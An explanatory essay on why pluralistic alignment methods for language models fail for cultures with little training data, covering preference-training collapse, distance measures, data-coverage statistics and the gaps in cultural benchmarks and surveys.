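# Why pluralistic alignment fails for cultures absent from training data

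## Pluralistic alignment and three explanations of its cultural gaps

AI alignment means fitting the behaviour of an AI system to human intentions and values. Most alignment methods proceed as though people shared a single set of values. Pluralistic alignment is a branch of alignment research that tries to make language models represent several value systems instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) set out the definitions of pluralistic alignment that much later work has used.

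Methods built on those definitions tend to work worst for cultures with little or no text in the training data, either throughout training or only in its later stages. There are three main explanations. The training data may contain too little about these cultures, it may lean toward Western and English-language sources, or the methods may serve only communities that somebody named in advance. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how developers train language models.

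### How developers train a language model

A large language model starts with pretraining. A training program runs through an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the model predicts each next word a little better. If seventy writers in the collection answered a question one way and thirty another way, the model predicts best by giving those answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to carry a rough record of how the people who wrote its data disagree, though that record would leave out anyone who wrote none of the data.

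Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Sorensen (2025) reports in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that a pretrained model matches the spread of human answers comparatively well but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains prompts with sample answers to imitate, while in preference training it contains people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers also fine-tune many recent models on reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics and code.

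Cultural content is much scarcer in post-training data than in pretraining data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled samples from popular public datasets and found cultural content in 65% of the pretraining sample, 12% of the instruction data, 18% of the preference data and under 1% of the reasoning data. These figures are rough because the pretraining sample heavily overrepresented small languages and human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. However, the drop to under 1% is too large to be explained by labelling noise.

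Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of computation, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the main weights fixed. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices eight numbers wide hold 65,536 values instead of about 16.8 million. Adapters this small make it practical to train one for each community, provided there is text to train it on.

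### Why preference training produces one set of values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its initial behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model.

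The merging of values begins with the reward model, which receives the question and the answers but no information about who was choosing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, even to students who need it. The paper also proves that a reward model fitted in the standard way combines the preferences of all groups of raters into a single ranking by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of the alternatives.

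Optimisation then sharpens that ranking. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through the case of two answers. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer y. The ideal end point of RLHF or DPO is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives y, π_ref(y) is the probability before preference training, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. Take an 80/20 split and a starting model that finds both answers equally likely. With β at 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to the 10th power, about a million to one, and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the ideal end point,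 but this is the direction in which they push.

So "average", the usual word for what preference training produces, is a little misleading. In the two-answer case, the minority's view almost disappears instead of being blended into a compromise. *CuMA* (2026) describes the other possibility, "mean collapse", in which a single model fitted to conflicting cultural values produces generic answers that suit no group. The outcome presumably depends on whether a middle answer is available. In either case, a culture that supplied few of the raters has little influence.

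The theory does not account for everything that post-training does to a model's range. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) followed one family of models through its training stages and measured how widely their simulated survey answers varied compared with real respondents' answers. About half the spread was lost during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and preference training then restored a little of it. Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model on its own when every question in the dataset has exactly one target answer, because the best-scoring model then gives that answer with certainty, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. The narrowing is not always harmful. *SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions at predicting human answers and found that post-training helped on questions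 where people largely agree, by up to 40 points on the benchmark's score, but hurt on the questions that divided them most.

### The three aims of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do. A hypothetical survey question from Slocum and colleagues, "What is the best way to reduce income inequality?", can illustrate all three. In their imagined population, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation.

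**Overton pluralism** means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On the inequality question, an Overton-pluralistic reply would present all four policies and the case for each. The hard part is deciding which answers to include. Including too many produces false balance, and a list based on surveys leaves out positions that the survey designers didn't think to offer.

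**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user names, such as a culture, a political school or a particular value. If the user asks for the view of a community in which most people favour job training, the model should choose job training, for reasons that members of the community would recognise. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a changed answer is not necessarily a success, since a group label can also trigger a stereotype. Distinguishing a faithful answer from a stereotype requires comparing it with what members of the group actually think.

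**Distributional pluralism** means matching how often each answer occurs in a chosen population. The model's answers over many repetitions, or the probabilities it assigns to the options, should be close to 55, 20, 15 and 10%. This requires a definite population and some record of its answers. A model can match the population as a whole without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal groups, one favouring an option by 80 to 20 and the other opposing it by 80 to 20. A model that swaps the two groups' answers gets both groups badly wrong but still reproduces the overall 50/50 split exactly.

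These aims can conflict. An Overton reply presents the tax-cut position in full, while a distributional model produces it one time in ten. The published evidence on cultures covers only some of the aims. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by aim and by the people whose judgments defined success, and found 17 country or regional evaluations, all of steerable or distributional pluralism.

### Jensen-Shannon distance

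Researchers often score distributional pluralism with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two sets of answer shares differ. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no answer in common, so lower is closer. To compute it, average the two distributions P and Q option by option to get a midpoint M. Then measure how far each lies from the midpoint, average the two results and take the square root:

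distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

KL(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of P × log₂(P/M). An option with a zero share in P adds nothing to the sum.

If a population divides 80/20 on a yes-or-no question and a model always says yes, the midpoint between them is 90/10. The population's divergence from the midpoint is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), or about 0.064, and the model's is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.152. The average is 0.108, and its square root is 0.33. A model that reversed the population's answers to 20/80 would score 0.53. Figures from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers report the divergence before taking the square root, and others use natural logarithms, which would change the 0.33 to 0.27.

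Sorensen and colleagues used the measure on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international opinion surveys. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 13B was 0.40 from Japanese respondents and 0.37 from American ones. After post-training, the distances rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so even the pretrained model was further from either group than the groups were from each other. Llama 2 is old by now, but *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found a change in the same direction in the newer Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on every task it tested.

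### Two families of methods

A community model is a small language model fine-tuned on one community's text. It writes comments for a larger model to use. In the best-known system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), the larger model summarises the comments, selects one, or combines the answer distributions they produce, depending on the aim.

A persona method changes only the prompt. It describes a person or group to the model and asks for the answer they would give, as in role-play prompting. The description can be as brief as a nationality or as detailed as a survey respondent's profile.

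### Three explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is that there is too little text. A community model needs enough writing to train on, and a persona method can only elicit knowledge the larger model already has. Sahu and colleagues criticise prompting methods for assuming that this cultural knowledge is present. If scarcity is the cause, adding text about a group should improve the answers given on its behalf, and rewording the prompt or reweighting the existing data should achieve little. Sorensen and colleagues expect this improvement because a model pretrained to match the proportions in its data will shift as the data shifts.

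The second explanation is a tilt toward Western and English-language sources. On this account, the model was trained on text about the group, but other material outweighs that text or post-training has made it hard to elicit. Rebalancing the data or changing the post-training should then help without any new text.

Dierking and colleagues show on a small scale what that would look like. They fine-tuned models toward one end of a cultural-value scale, for example toward individualism and away from collectivism. At first the models could answer from either end on request. As training continued, they lost the ability to answer from the opposing end, in most cases because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of this ability. Because the models had originally learned both ends of the scale, the result is relevant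 to cultures that later training has pushed aside, but it gives no reason to expect the same recovery for a culture that a model never learned.

The third explanation is advance listing, which means somebody must name the communities before building the system. A pool of community models serves only the communities in it, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that no later reweighting can recover a missing group. If listing is at fault, a method that accepts free descriptions of groups should do better, even without new training text. Sorensen's dissertation gives some support for this idea. It replaces demographic labels with value profiles, which are short written statements of what a person seems to care about, inferred from that person's earlier judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those judgments, and groups formed from the profiles predicted people's answers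 far better than demographic groupings of the same size.

This last prediction is hard to test because a description of a group also gives the model information about it. If the description runs to several pages and explains the group's customs, any improvement may come entirely from that information rather than from not being limited to a list. A fair test would use short descriptions and groups whose values the model can already make sense of.

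All three explanations can be true of the same culture. A people may have published little, have that little swamped by English-language material, and be missing from every developer's list of communities. A single remedy might then fail because another obstacle remains, so its failure would not show that it addressed the wrong cause. Success can also be hard to interpret, because adding a community model for a missing group both puts the group on the list and brings in new text about it. The scarcity and listing explanations therefore both predict an improvement.

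## What it means for a culture to be absent from training data

Whether a remedy can help a culture depends on how much text from that culture is in a model's training data. A culture is absent if the data contain little or no such text, and under-represented if they contain some, but far less than its share of the population would suggest. Bengali speakers are under-represented. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.6 billion words of Dutch and 6.2 billion words of Bengali in web text collected for training language models, although Bengali has roughly ten times as many speakers. A model can still learn a lot from six billion words, but it can't learn much from the few hundred pages that its data might contain from an absent culture.

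### Five kinds of absence

Some peoples have no digital text at all. Any group we can name has at least some text about it, but the Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean come close. They refuse contact, no outsider is known to understand their language, and the little that others have written about them comes from brief encounters and from watching at a distance. A model could learn almost nothing from these accounts about what the Sentinelese value, so neither a community model nor a persona method would have usable data.

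Other peoples have text, but outsiders supplied its content. The Ankave of Papua New Guinea are probably an example. Their language is one of about 1,800 listed on the Hugging Face page for *fineweb-2*, the published version of Penedo and colleagues' collection. For a language this small, the text is likely to be scripture. They found that Bible and Wikipedia sites supplied more than half the documents for 70% of the languages in the collection, with Bible sites contributing the most. At least two of the common Bible sites specialise in Papua New Guinea. Ankave speakers may well have helped with the translation, but the stories and moral teaching come from elsewhere. A model trained on such text could learn to write Ankave sentences without learning anything about how the Ankave marry, trade or settle disputes.

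A third group has plenty of text in pretraining but hardly any in post-training. Persian speakers seem to be in this position. Persian was the main language of 0.70% of the pages in the July 2026 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from. Arabic's share was slightly smaller (0.65%), and English's was far larger (40.6%). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues from these figures that Persian has enough digital text but too little annotated data, meaning text that people have labelled for a particular task. Annotated data and post-training data only partly overlap, because developers also generate post-training data with other models. Even so, a model is likely to learn a good deal about Iran in pretraining but get little training in using it.

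Text can also disappear under a broader label. Penedo and colleagues counted 345 million words of Egyptian Arabic and 32.8 billion words of Standard Arabic, but some of the Egyptian writing was probably counted as Standard. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who built a translation system for 1,600 languages at Meta, acknowledge in *Omnilingual MT* that they sometimes file dialect text under the code for Arabic as a whole. People find the distinction difficult too. In *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), volunteers labelled lines of web text by language. Of the 2,043 lines that received two different labels, 1,218 were labelled as two kinds of Arabic. Place names cause the same problem. If a developer labels Hausa, Amhara and Zulu writing "Africa", a user who asks for the Hausa view gets a blend of all three.

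Finally, a group may have text but no entry in the method. The Kurds have no state of their own and live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Penedo and colleagues counted 236 million words of Central Kurdish, almost as many as the 240 million words of Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. A method with one entry per country would have an entry for Ethiopians but none for Kurds, and a Kurdish user in Erbil would get the Iraqi entry. More Kurdish text would not help until somebody added an entry for Kurds.

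Only the Sentinelese and the Ankave lack text in the strict sense. There is plenty of Persian, Egyptian and Kurdish writing, but what developers do with it puts these groups at a disadvantage.

### How many languages have usable web text

People use more than 7,000 languages, and software can find at least a little web text in about 2,000 of them. Penedo and colleagues processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and obtained text for 1,868 combinations of a language and a script (a language with two alphabets counts twice), excluding English, which has a separate collection. Of these, 1,226 had more than 100 documents, 474 had more than 1,000, and 203 had at least 10,000. Alastruey and colleagues also found text in just over 2,000 languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) reached 2,282 by combining Common Crawl with existing datasets, but classed only 155 as having high or medium resources.

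There is no agreed threshold for "usable". About 3% of the world's languages meet a threshold of 10,000 documents, which is a low bar for learning a language and probably a lower one for learning a culture. About 7% meet a threshold of 1,000.

Coverage looks better when one counts people instead of languages. Alastruey and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the world's population speak one of the 200 most used languages as a first or second language. The remaining 12% is still nearly a billion people, and many of the 88% are writing in a second language, which may not be the one they use at home.

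These counts depend on the software as well as on the web. Before sorting text by language, a developer runs a language-identification program, which can only assign the labels it has, so it discards or mislabels text in any other language. The program that Penedo and colleagues used recognises 1,880 languages, which is close to the number they found, so its labels may have limited the count. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) used a much shorter set of labels and counted 160 languages in Common Crawl. The twelvefold difference cannot all be due to three years of change in the web, because *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) credits a web-crawling project called An Crúbadán with finding small amounts of text in about 2,000 languages as early as 2007.

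Language-identification errors can make a corpus look larger than it is. When a small language has a large relative, text in the large language can make up more than 90% of what the software collects for the small one. Penedo and colleagues added a filter to remove such text, but their collection still has 506 million words of Middle High German, which nobody has spoken for about five centuries. That is more than twice the figure for Amharic, and presumably much of it is mislabelled.

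Errors in identifying languages also hide text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that programs covering more than a few hundred languages learn most of the smaller ones from religious texts. Such a program will recognise an Ankave gospel more easily than an Ankave forum post. This partly explains the large share of Bible text found in these languages, as Penedo and colleagues also suggest. There may be more everyday writing in them online than anyone has found, but nobody knows how much.

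Even text that the software finds may never reach a model. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a technical report on an open model with a trillion parameters, reports that multilingual data in about 30 languages makes up 4% of the pretraining corpus. The developers found that lower-quality data in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could noticeably reduce the model's scores on English and Chinese benchmarks. A developer who cares mainly about those benchmarks has a reason to leave other languages out. The incentive to include a language much smaller than Arabic or Japanese is presumably even weaker.

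### Why a language is not a culture

Counting languages gives only a rough idea of which cultures are present. Sahu and colleagues tagged samples of CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining dataset, for the places that their cultural content depends on. In the Spanish samples, Spain accounted for 32% of the cultural content that had a location and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Argentina also accounted for 13%, and Colombia and Chile for about 4% each. Honduras isn't in the top five, so Honduran culture may be hard to find in the data even though Spanish is one of the best-documented languages in the world.

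The former colonial power does not always dominate the cultural content in its language. In the Portuguese samples, 74% of the cultural content tied to a location concerned Brazil and 11% concerned Portugal. The English content was more spread out, with 18% concerning the United States and 8% concerning India. Identifying which cultures are represented therefore requires examining the content within each language.

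A country is also not the same as a culture. Ethiopia accounted for 73% of the located cultural content in Amharic, but Amharic is the first language of only a minority of Ethiopians. We can't tell from the "Ethiopia" tag whether these samples describe Oromo life in detail or barely mention it.

The mismatch also works the other way, because a people may write mostly in a language other than its own. Alastruey and colleagues give Spanish as the natural language to pair with K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, and with Mískito, which is spoken on the Caribbean coast of Nicaragua and Honduras, because it is the large language that native speakers of both know well. They also describe a common pattern in which younger people move to the cities and become more fluent in the official language than in their grandparents' language. If young K'iche' people follow this pattern, much of what they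 post online will be in Spanish and will be counted as Spanish text. K'iche' culture may then be better represented than the amount of K'iche' text suggests.

Counting by language and country together helps somewhat. *Mapping Languages* (2020) sorted web text this way and found 1,916 language-country combinations with at least a million words each. This method separates Mexican Spanish from Chilean Spanish, but it can't separate K'iche' people who write in Spanish from other Guatemalans who do.

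Adding languages to a dataset brings in more places. When Sahu and colleagues added languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, the number of places kept rising while the cultural share of the data levelled off. They warn that translation doesn't have this benefit, since a mathematics problem translated from English into Swahili contains no more about East Africa than the original.

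### Cultural content at each stage of training

Sahu and colleagues used Command A, a language model made by Cohere, to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The model labelled each item as one kind of cultural content (facts and traditions, values, social behaviour, stereotypes, or general cultural references) or as having none. The table gives their results for seven of the datasets, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

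| Dataset | Purpose | Items tagged | Cultural share | Cultural items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% | 559,000 |
| Dolci | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12% | 182,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 18% | 11,000 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% | 800 |
| Aya | Crowdsourced instructions | 134,000 | 68% | 91,000 |
| PRISM | Crowdsourced preferences | 8,000 | 50% | 4,000 |
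| ShareLM | Conversations with users | 2,910,000 | 24% | 696,000 |

Cultural content makes up 18% of the preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and 12% of the instruction dataset, Dolci. UltraFeedback still contains less cultural content in total because it is a much smaller dataset. Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline from stage to stage and write that the preference data contain less cultural content than the instruction data, which is true of the total amount but not of the share.

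The reason is mathematics, which makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci items but only 4% of the UltraFeedback items. Within individual subjects, the decline that Sahu and colleagues describe mostly reappears. The cultural share in the humanities and arts falls from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback, and UltraFeedback's share is lower than Dolci's in seven of the eleven subject categories. The drop from pretraining to post-training is more consistent, appearing in every subject except code, which has almost no cultural content in any of the datasets.

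Part of that drop comes from how Sahu and colleagues measured it. They tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a web page has more room than a two-line question to mention a festival or a local currency. On the other hand, they left code and tool-use data out of the Dolci sample, so the cultural share of all of Dolci is probably below 12%.

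The crowdsourced datasets show that post-training data can include plenty of cultural content. People from many countries wrote the Aya prompts, 68% of which have cultural content. The ShareLM conversations give some idea of demand, since about 24% of what users asked in them was cultural, twice the share in Dolci.

The reliability of these figures depends on the tagger. Three native speakers per language checked a set of 100 prompts, and Sahu and colleagues compared the majority's labels with the model's using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the culture label, alpha ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, with 0.27 in English. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require at least 0.67. Agreement among the human annotators was no better, at 0.24 to 0.57. None of the six languages was from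 sub-Saharan Africa, so nobody knows how well the tagger recognises, say, Yoruba culture.

These scores may slightly understate how reliable the shares in the table are, because annotators chose among seven labels, and two people who both saw cultural content but disagreed about its kind counted as disagreeing. In a second check, the tagger gave the expected label to between 68% and 100% of items from four cultural benchmarks, but this overstates the tagger's accuracy because its instructions included examples from those same benchmarks. The large drops are too big to be explained by this much noise, but the figures are too rough to support strong conclusions about the gap between Dolci and UltraFeedback.

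The tagger's labels for places matched people's labels much better, with an alpha of 0.85 or higher in every language except Korean. A few places account for much of the cultural content, and a great many others have very little each. India was the most frequent location in both CulturaX and Dolci. The 50 most frequent locations in CulturaX included only one each in Africa, South America and North America.

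This ranking doesn't show how much text each place has in the full dataset, because Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX but only 10,000 from each other language, regardless of how much text that language had. A country with several written languages could therefore appear in several samples, while most of Latin America had to share the Spanish and Portuguese ones. That probably helps explain why India ranks so high and South America so low. Africa's position is harder to explain by sampling alone, since the continent has far more languages than are widely used in South America. The more likely reason is that few African languages have enough web text to be in CulturaX.

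### Nigeria is under-represented, not absent

Nigeria is present in training data, even though it is the usual test case for a culture that language models serve badly. English is its official language, so any large English corpus includes a great deal of Nigerian writing. The web also has enough Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language that tens of millions of people speak, for volunteers to label it for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. The team used an automatic filter to remove stray English from the other languages, but had to exempt Pidgin because the filter misclassified too much of it as English. Some Nigerian text is therefore probably in training data under the label "English".

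The shortage is relative to population. In the English samples from CulturaX, the five most frequent locations were, in order, the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Canada had 3.4% of the cultural content linked to a location. Nigeria had a smaller share, although its population is about five times Canada's.

Models do poorly on Nigeria, perhaps as a result. On BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries and regions, the small multilingual model that Sahu and colleagues started from scored 63% on the United States and 23% on Nigeria, the lowest of the sixteen places and below North Korea's 31%. When the questions were in the local language, the score for Nigeria fell to 11%.

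The label "Nigeria" also covers many cultures. The country has hundreds of languages, and its largest peoples, the Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, differ in religion and history. A score for "Nigeria" is weak evidence about any one of these peoples, and some of the smaller ones may really be absent from the data.

Tests on Nigeria are therefore more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. A method that can't represent Nigerians, who have written a great deal in English, will probably do no better for the Ankave. But a method that works for Nigerians may work because the model was trained on so much Nigerian text, and the Ankave have nothing comparable.

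## How cultural failure is measured, and which cultures the tests leave out

A low score on BLEnD means a model doesn't know everyday facts about a place. A model can also know the facts but misjudge what people there care about, or get the typical opinion right but miss how much people disagree. Researchers use different tests for these failures, and nearly all the tests require answers from members of the culture.

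### Three ways to get a culture wrong

The simplest failure is getting a fact wrong. For example, a model might plan an Egyptian company's week around a Saturday and Sunday weekend, when the usual weekend in Egypt is Friday and Saturday.

A model can also attribute the wrong values to people. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer a survey question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" less than 1%. About 31% of real Russian respondents chose "unacceptable" and 42% chose "acceptable". The model's written answer cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality, so a reader who didn't know the survey results might well have believed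 it.

In the third failure, a model matches a country's average answer but not how much people's answers vary. Suppose half of a country strongly agrees with a statement, the other half strongly disagrees, and a model always picks the midpoint of the five-point scale. The model's average matches the country's exactly, although nobody in the country chose the midpoint.

Whether a test catches a model's failure to represent a culture depends on the measure. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a model that always picks the midpoint of a five-point scale would get a perfect score when averages are compared. The Jensen-Shannon distance would be 1, the worst possible, because the model and the population have no answer in common. But this distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly disagrees, a model that answers "disagree"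 and one that answers "strongly agree" are both at distance 1. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the earth mover's distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. As a share of the largest possible move, "disagree" is then 0.25 away, "strongly agree" is 1 away, and the midpoint answer for the divided country is 0.5 away.

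The distance between a model's predictions and a group's actual answers can be small even when the model leaves out a minority view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it omits the third opinion entirely.

### Comparing a model with a national survey

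The usual source of reference answers about values is the World Values Survey, whose teams interview a representative sample of each country's adults with a standard questionnaire. Durmus and colleagues took 353 questions from its seventh wave, added 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and published the result as GlobalOpinionQA. Scoring a model takes three steps:

1. Put each question and its options to the model, and record the probability it gives to each option.
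2. Work out what share of a country's respondents chose each option.
3. Subtract the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of shares from 1, and average the results over all the questions.

A score of 1 means the model and the respondents gave identical answers. When the prompt named no country, the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

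This method can detect wrong values and, because it compares whole distributions, a wrong spread of values. It doesn't test facts, and it works only at the country level because its second step merges everyone who lives in a country.

Survey answers may also reveal little about behavior. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write everyday scenarios that matched survey questions, such as a spouse suggesting that elderly parents move in, and had models rate possible actions. The models' survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Yao, Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap in people. Their 2026 paper, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, uses questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first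 in a given situation. A model could therefore match a country's survey answers and still give advice that people there would find strange.

### Tests of knowledge and norms

Knowledge tests mark a model's answers as right or wrong. CulturalBench uses multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions, written and checked by hand. BLEnD compares a model's short answers about food, family, work and festivals with the answers people in each place gave to the same questions. NormAd covers etiquette in 75 countries through short stories about social occasions, and the model has to judge whether somebody in each story behaved acceptably. Some prompts name only the country, others add a general value, and the most detailed state the relevant rule. A model that fails when given only the country but succeeds when given the rule can apply the norm but didn't know it.

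These tests detect wrong facts and some wrong beliefs about norms. They are poor at detecting a wrong spread of opinion, because most items have a single correct answer. They also rely on far fewer people than a survey does. Five people checked each CulturalBench question, which is enough to confirm a fact but not to measure opinion. If one person in ten holds a view, the chance that none of the five holds it is 59%.

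A test that needs few people can cover groups that a national survey doesn't separate from the rest of the country. BLEnD has separate entries for Assam in India and West Java in Indonesia. Its Nigerian entry covers only the north, with local-language questions in Hausa, so the low Nigerian scores reported earlier are not evidence about the Yoruba or the Igbo. NormAd is more limited because its stories draw on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian online guide to national customs, and can't include a people whose customs nobody has written up.

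### Cultures without reference answers

A survey score requires respondents, and survey teams often don't reach the cultures that have little text online. Both gaps have the same causes: a small population, remoteness, poverty, conflict, or a language that few outsiders speak. Models probably perform worst on these cultures, but nobody can compute the score that would confirm it. An average over the surveyed countries gives these cultures no weight.

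The World Values Survey aimed to cover 80 countries in its seventh wave. It reached 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from the German social science archive GESIS. Adding the European Values Study brings the total to 92. These include eight of Africa's 54 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and no Pacific island states. The Ankave of Papua New Guinea therefore have no reference answers in the combined data, even as part of a national average. An eighth wave, which began in January 2024, may add countries.

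The World Values Survey claims on its website to cover nearly 95% of the world's population. That figure includes every wave since 1981 and presumably counts everyone in a participating country, even people interviewers could not have talked to. For the seventh wave, GESIS lists interviews only in Hindi in India, only in Swahili in Kenya and only in Spanish in Guatemala, so a K'iche' speaker who knew no Spanish could not take part. There were no interviews in Kurdish either. Interviewers used Turkish in Turkey, Arabic in Iraq and Persian in Iran, and Syria isn't on the list. Nigeria had broader coverage, with interviews in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

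National surveys can also interview too few members of a small group to measure its views reliably, even when the group speaks the interviewer's language. For its fifth wave, the World Values Survey set a usual minimum of 1,200 interviews per country. A people that makes up 1% of the population would account for about twelve of them. If six of the twelve chose an answer, the true share among that people could plausibly be from 22% to 78%.

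Some of the gap comes from the surveys that AI researchers choose. Afrobarometer has surveyed around forty African countries, so reference answers exist for many of the African countries missing from the World Values Survey, though mostly on politics, government and the economy.

*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on World Values Survey answers and tested it in eleven countries on a second survey, the International Social Survey Programme. The second survey lacked comparable coverage of Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so for those three Luo and colleagues used a held-out fifth of the World Values Survey data. That is probably an easier test, because a model can do well on it by learning patterns specific to one questionnaire. The largest gain on their 100-point scale was about 12 points in Egypt, compared with fewer than 4 in the United States, and some of that difference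 may come from the change of test. They also ran the held-out test for the other eleven countries, and they compared richer and poorer countries only within the same survey. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show whether the African results would carry over to a different questionnaire. They also dropped any comparison in which either subgroup had fewer than ten matching respondents, which removes the smallest groups from the data.

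A developer with no answers from a culture might borrow those of a neighbour. Yao and colleagues found that substituting other cultures shifted the estimated values, even though three of their four societies share a Confucian heritage. Borrowed answers might still be better than a model's guess. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that people's answers in different countries were closer to one another than to the answers of models prompted to respond as those people. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers were about twice as far away. Some of that distance may be an artefact, because national averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model has to choose one option.

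### How far scores move with the question's format

Even where reference answers exist, the scores can be unstable. Khan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions. They chose questions with complete answers from fifteen countries, including only one in Africa, Nigeria. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, neither of which changes the question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Reordering the options could therefore shift a model's answers by more than a typical difference in national opinion.

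A second experiment tested preferences indirectly, through hiring. It used the six dimensions on which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures, such as individualism against collectivism. For each dimension, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 100 cover letters in two versions with opposite values, then asked models which version they preferred. They varied four features of the question: whether the model rated the letters together or separately, whether it had to give reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether the model played a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers coach.

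Of the 24 combinations of a dimension and a change, 14 produced a statistically significant shift, when chance alone would produce about one. Asking for reasons first produced the largest shift, moving the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Preferences about hierarchy hardly moved under any of the changes. Some of this instability is reasonable, since an applicant may well like a different letter from the one a manager likes.

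Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues later ran a similar test on eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o's answers ranked the countries. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint in every comparison, which left no ranking. Post-training may have taught the model to choose the neutral answer whenever it can, so that answer isn't necessarily the truer one. A paper that used only one scale would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts.

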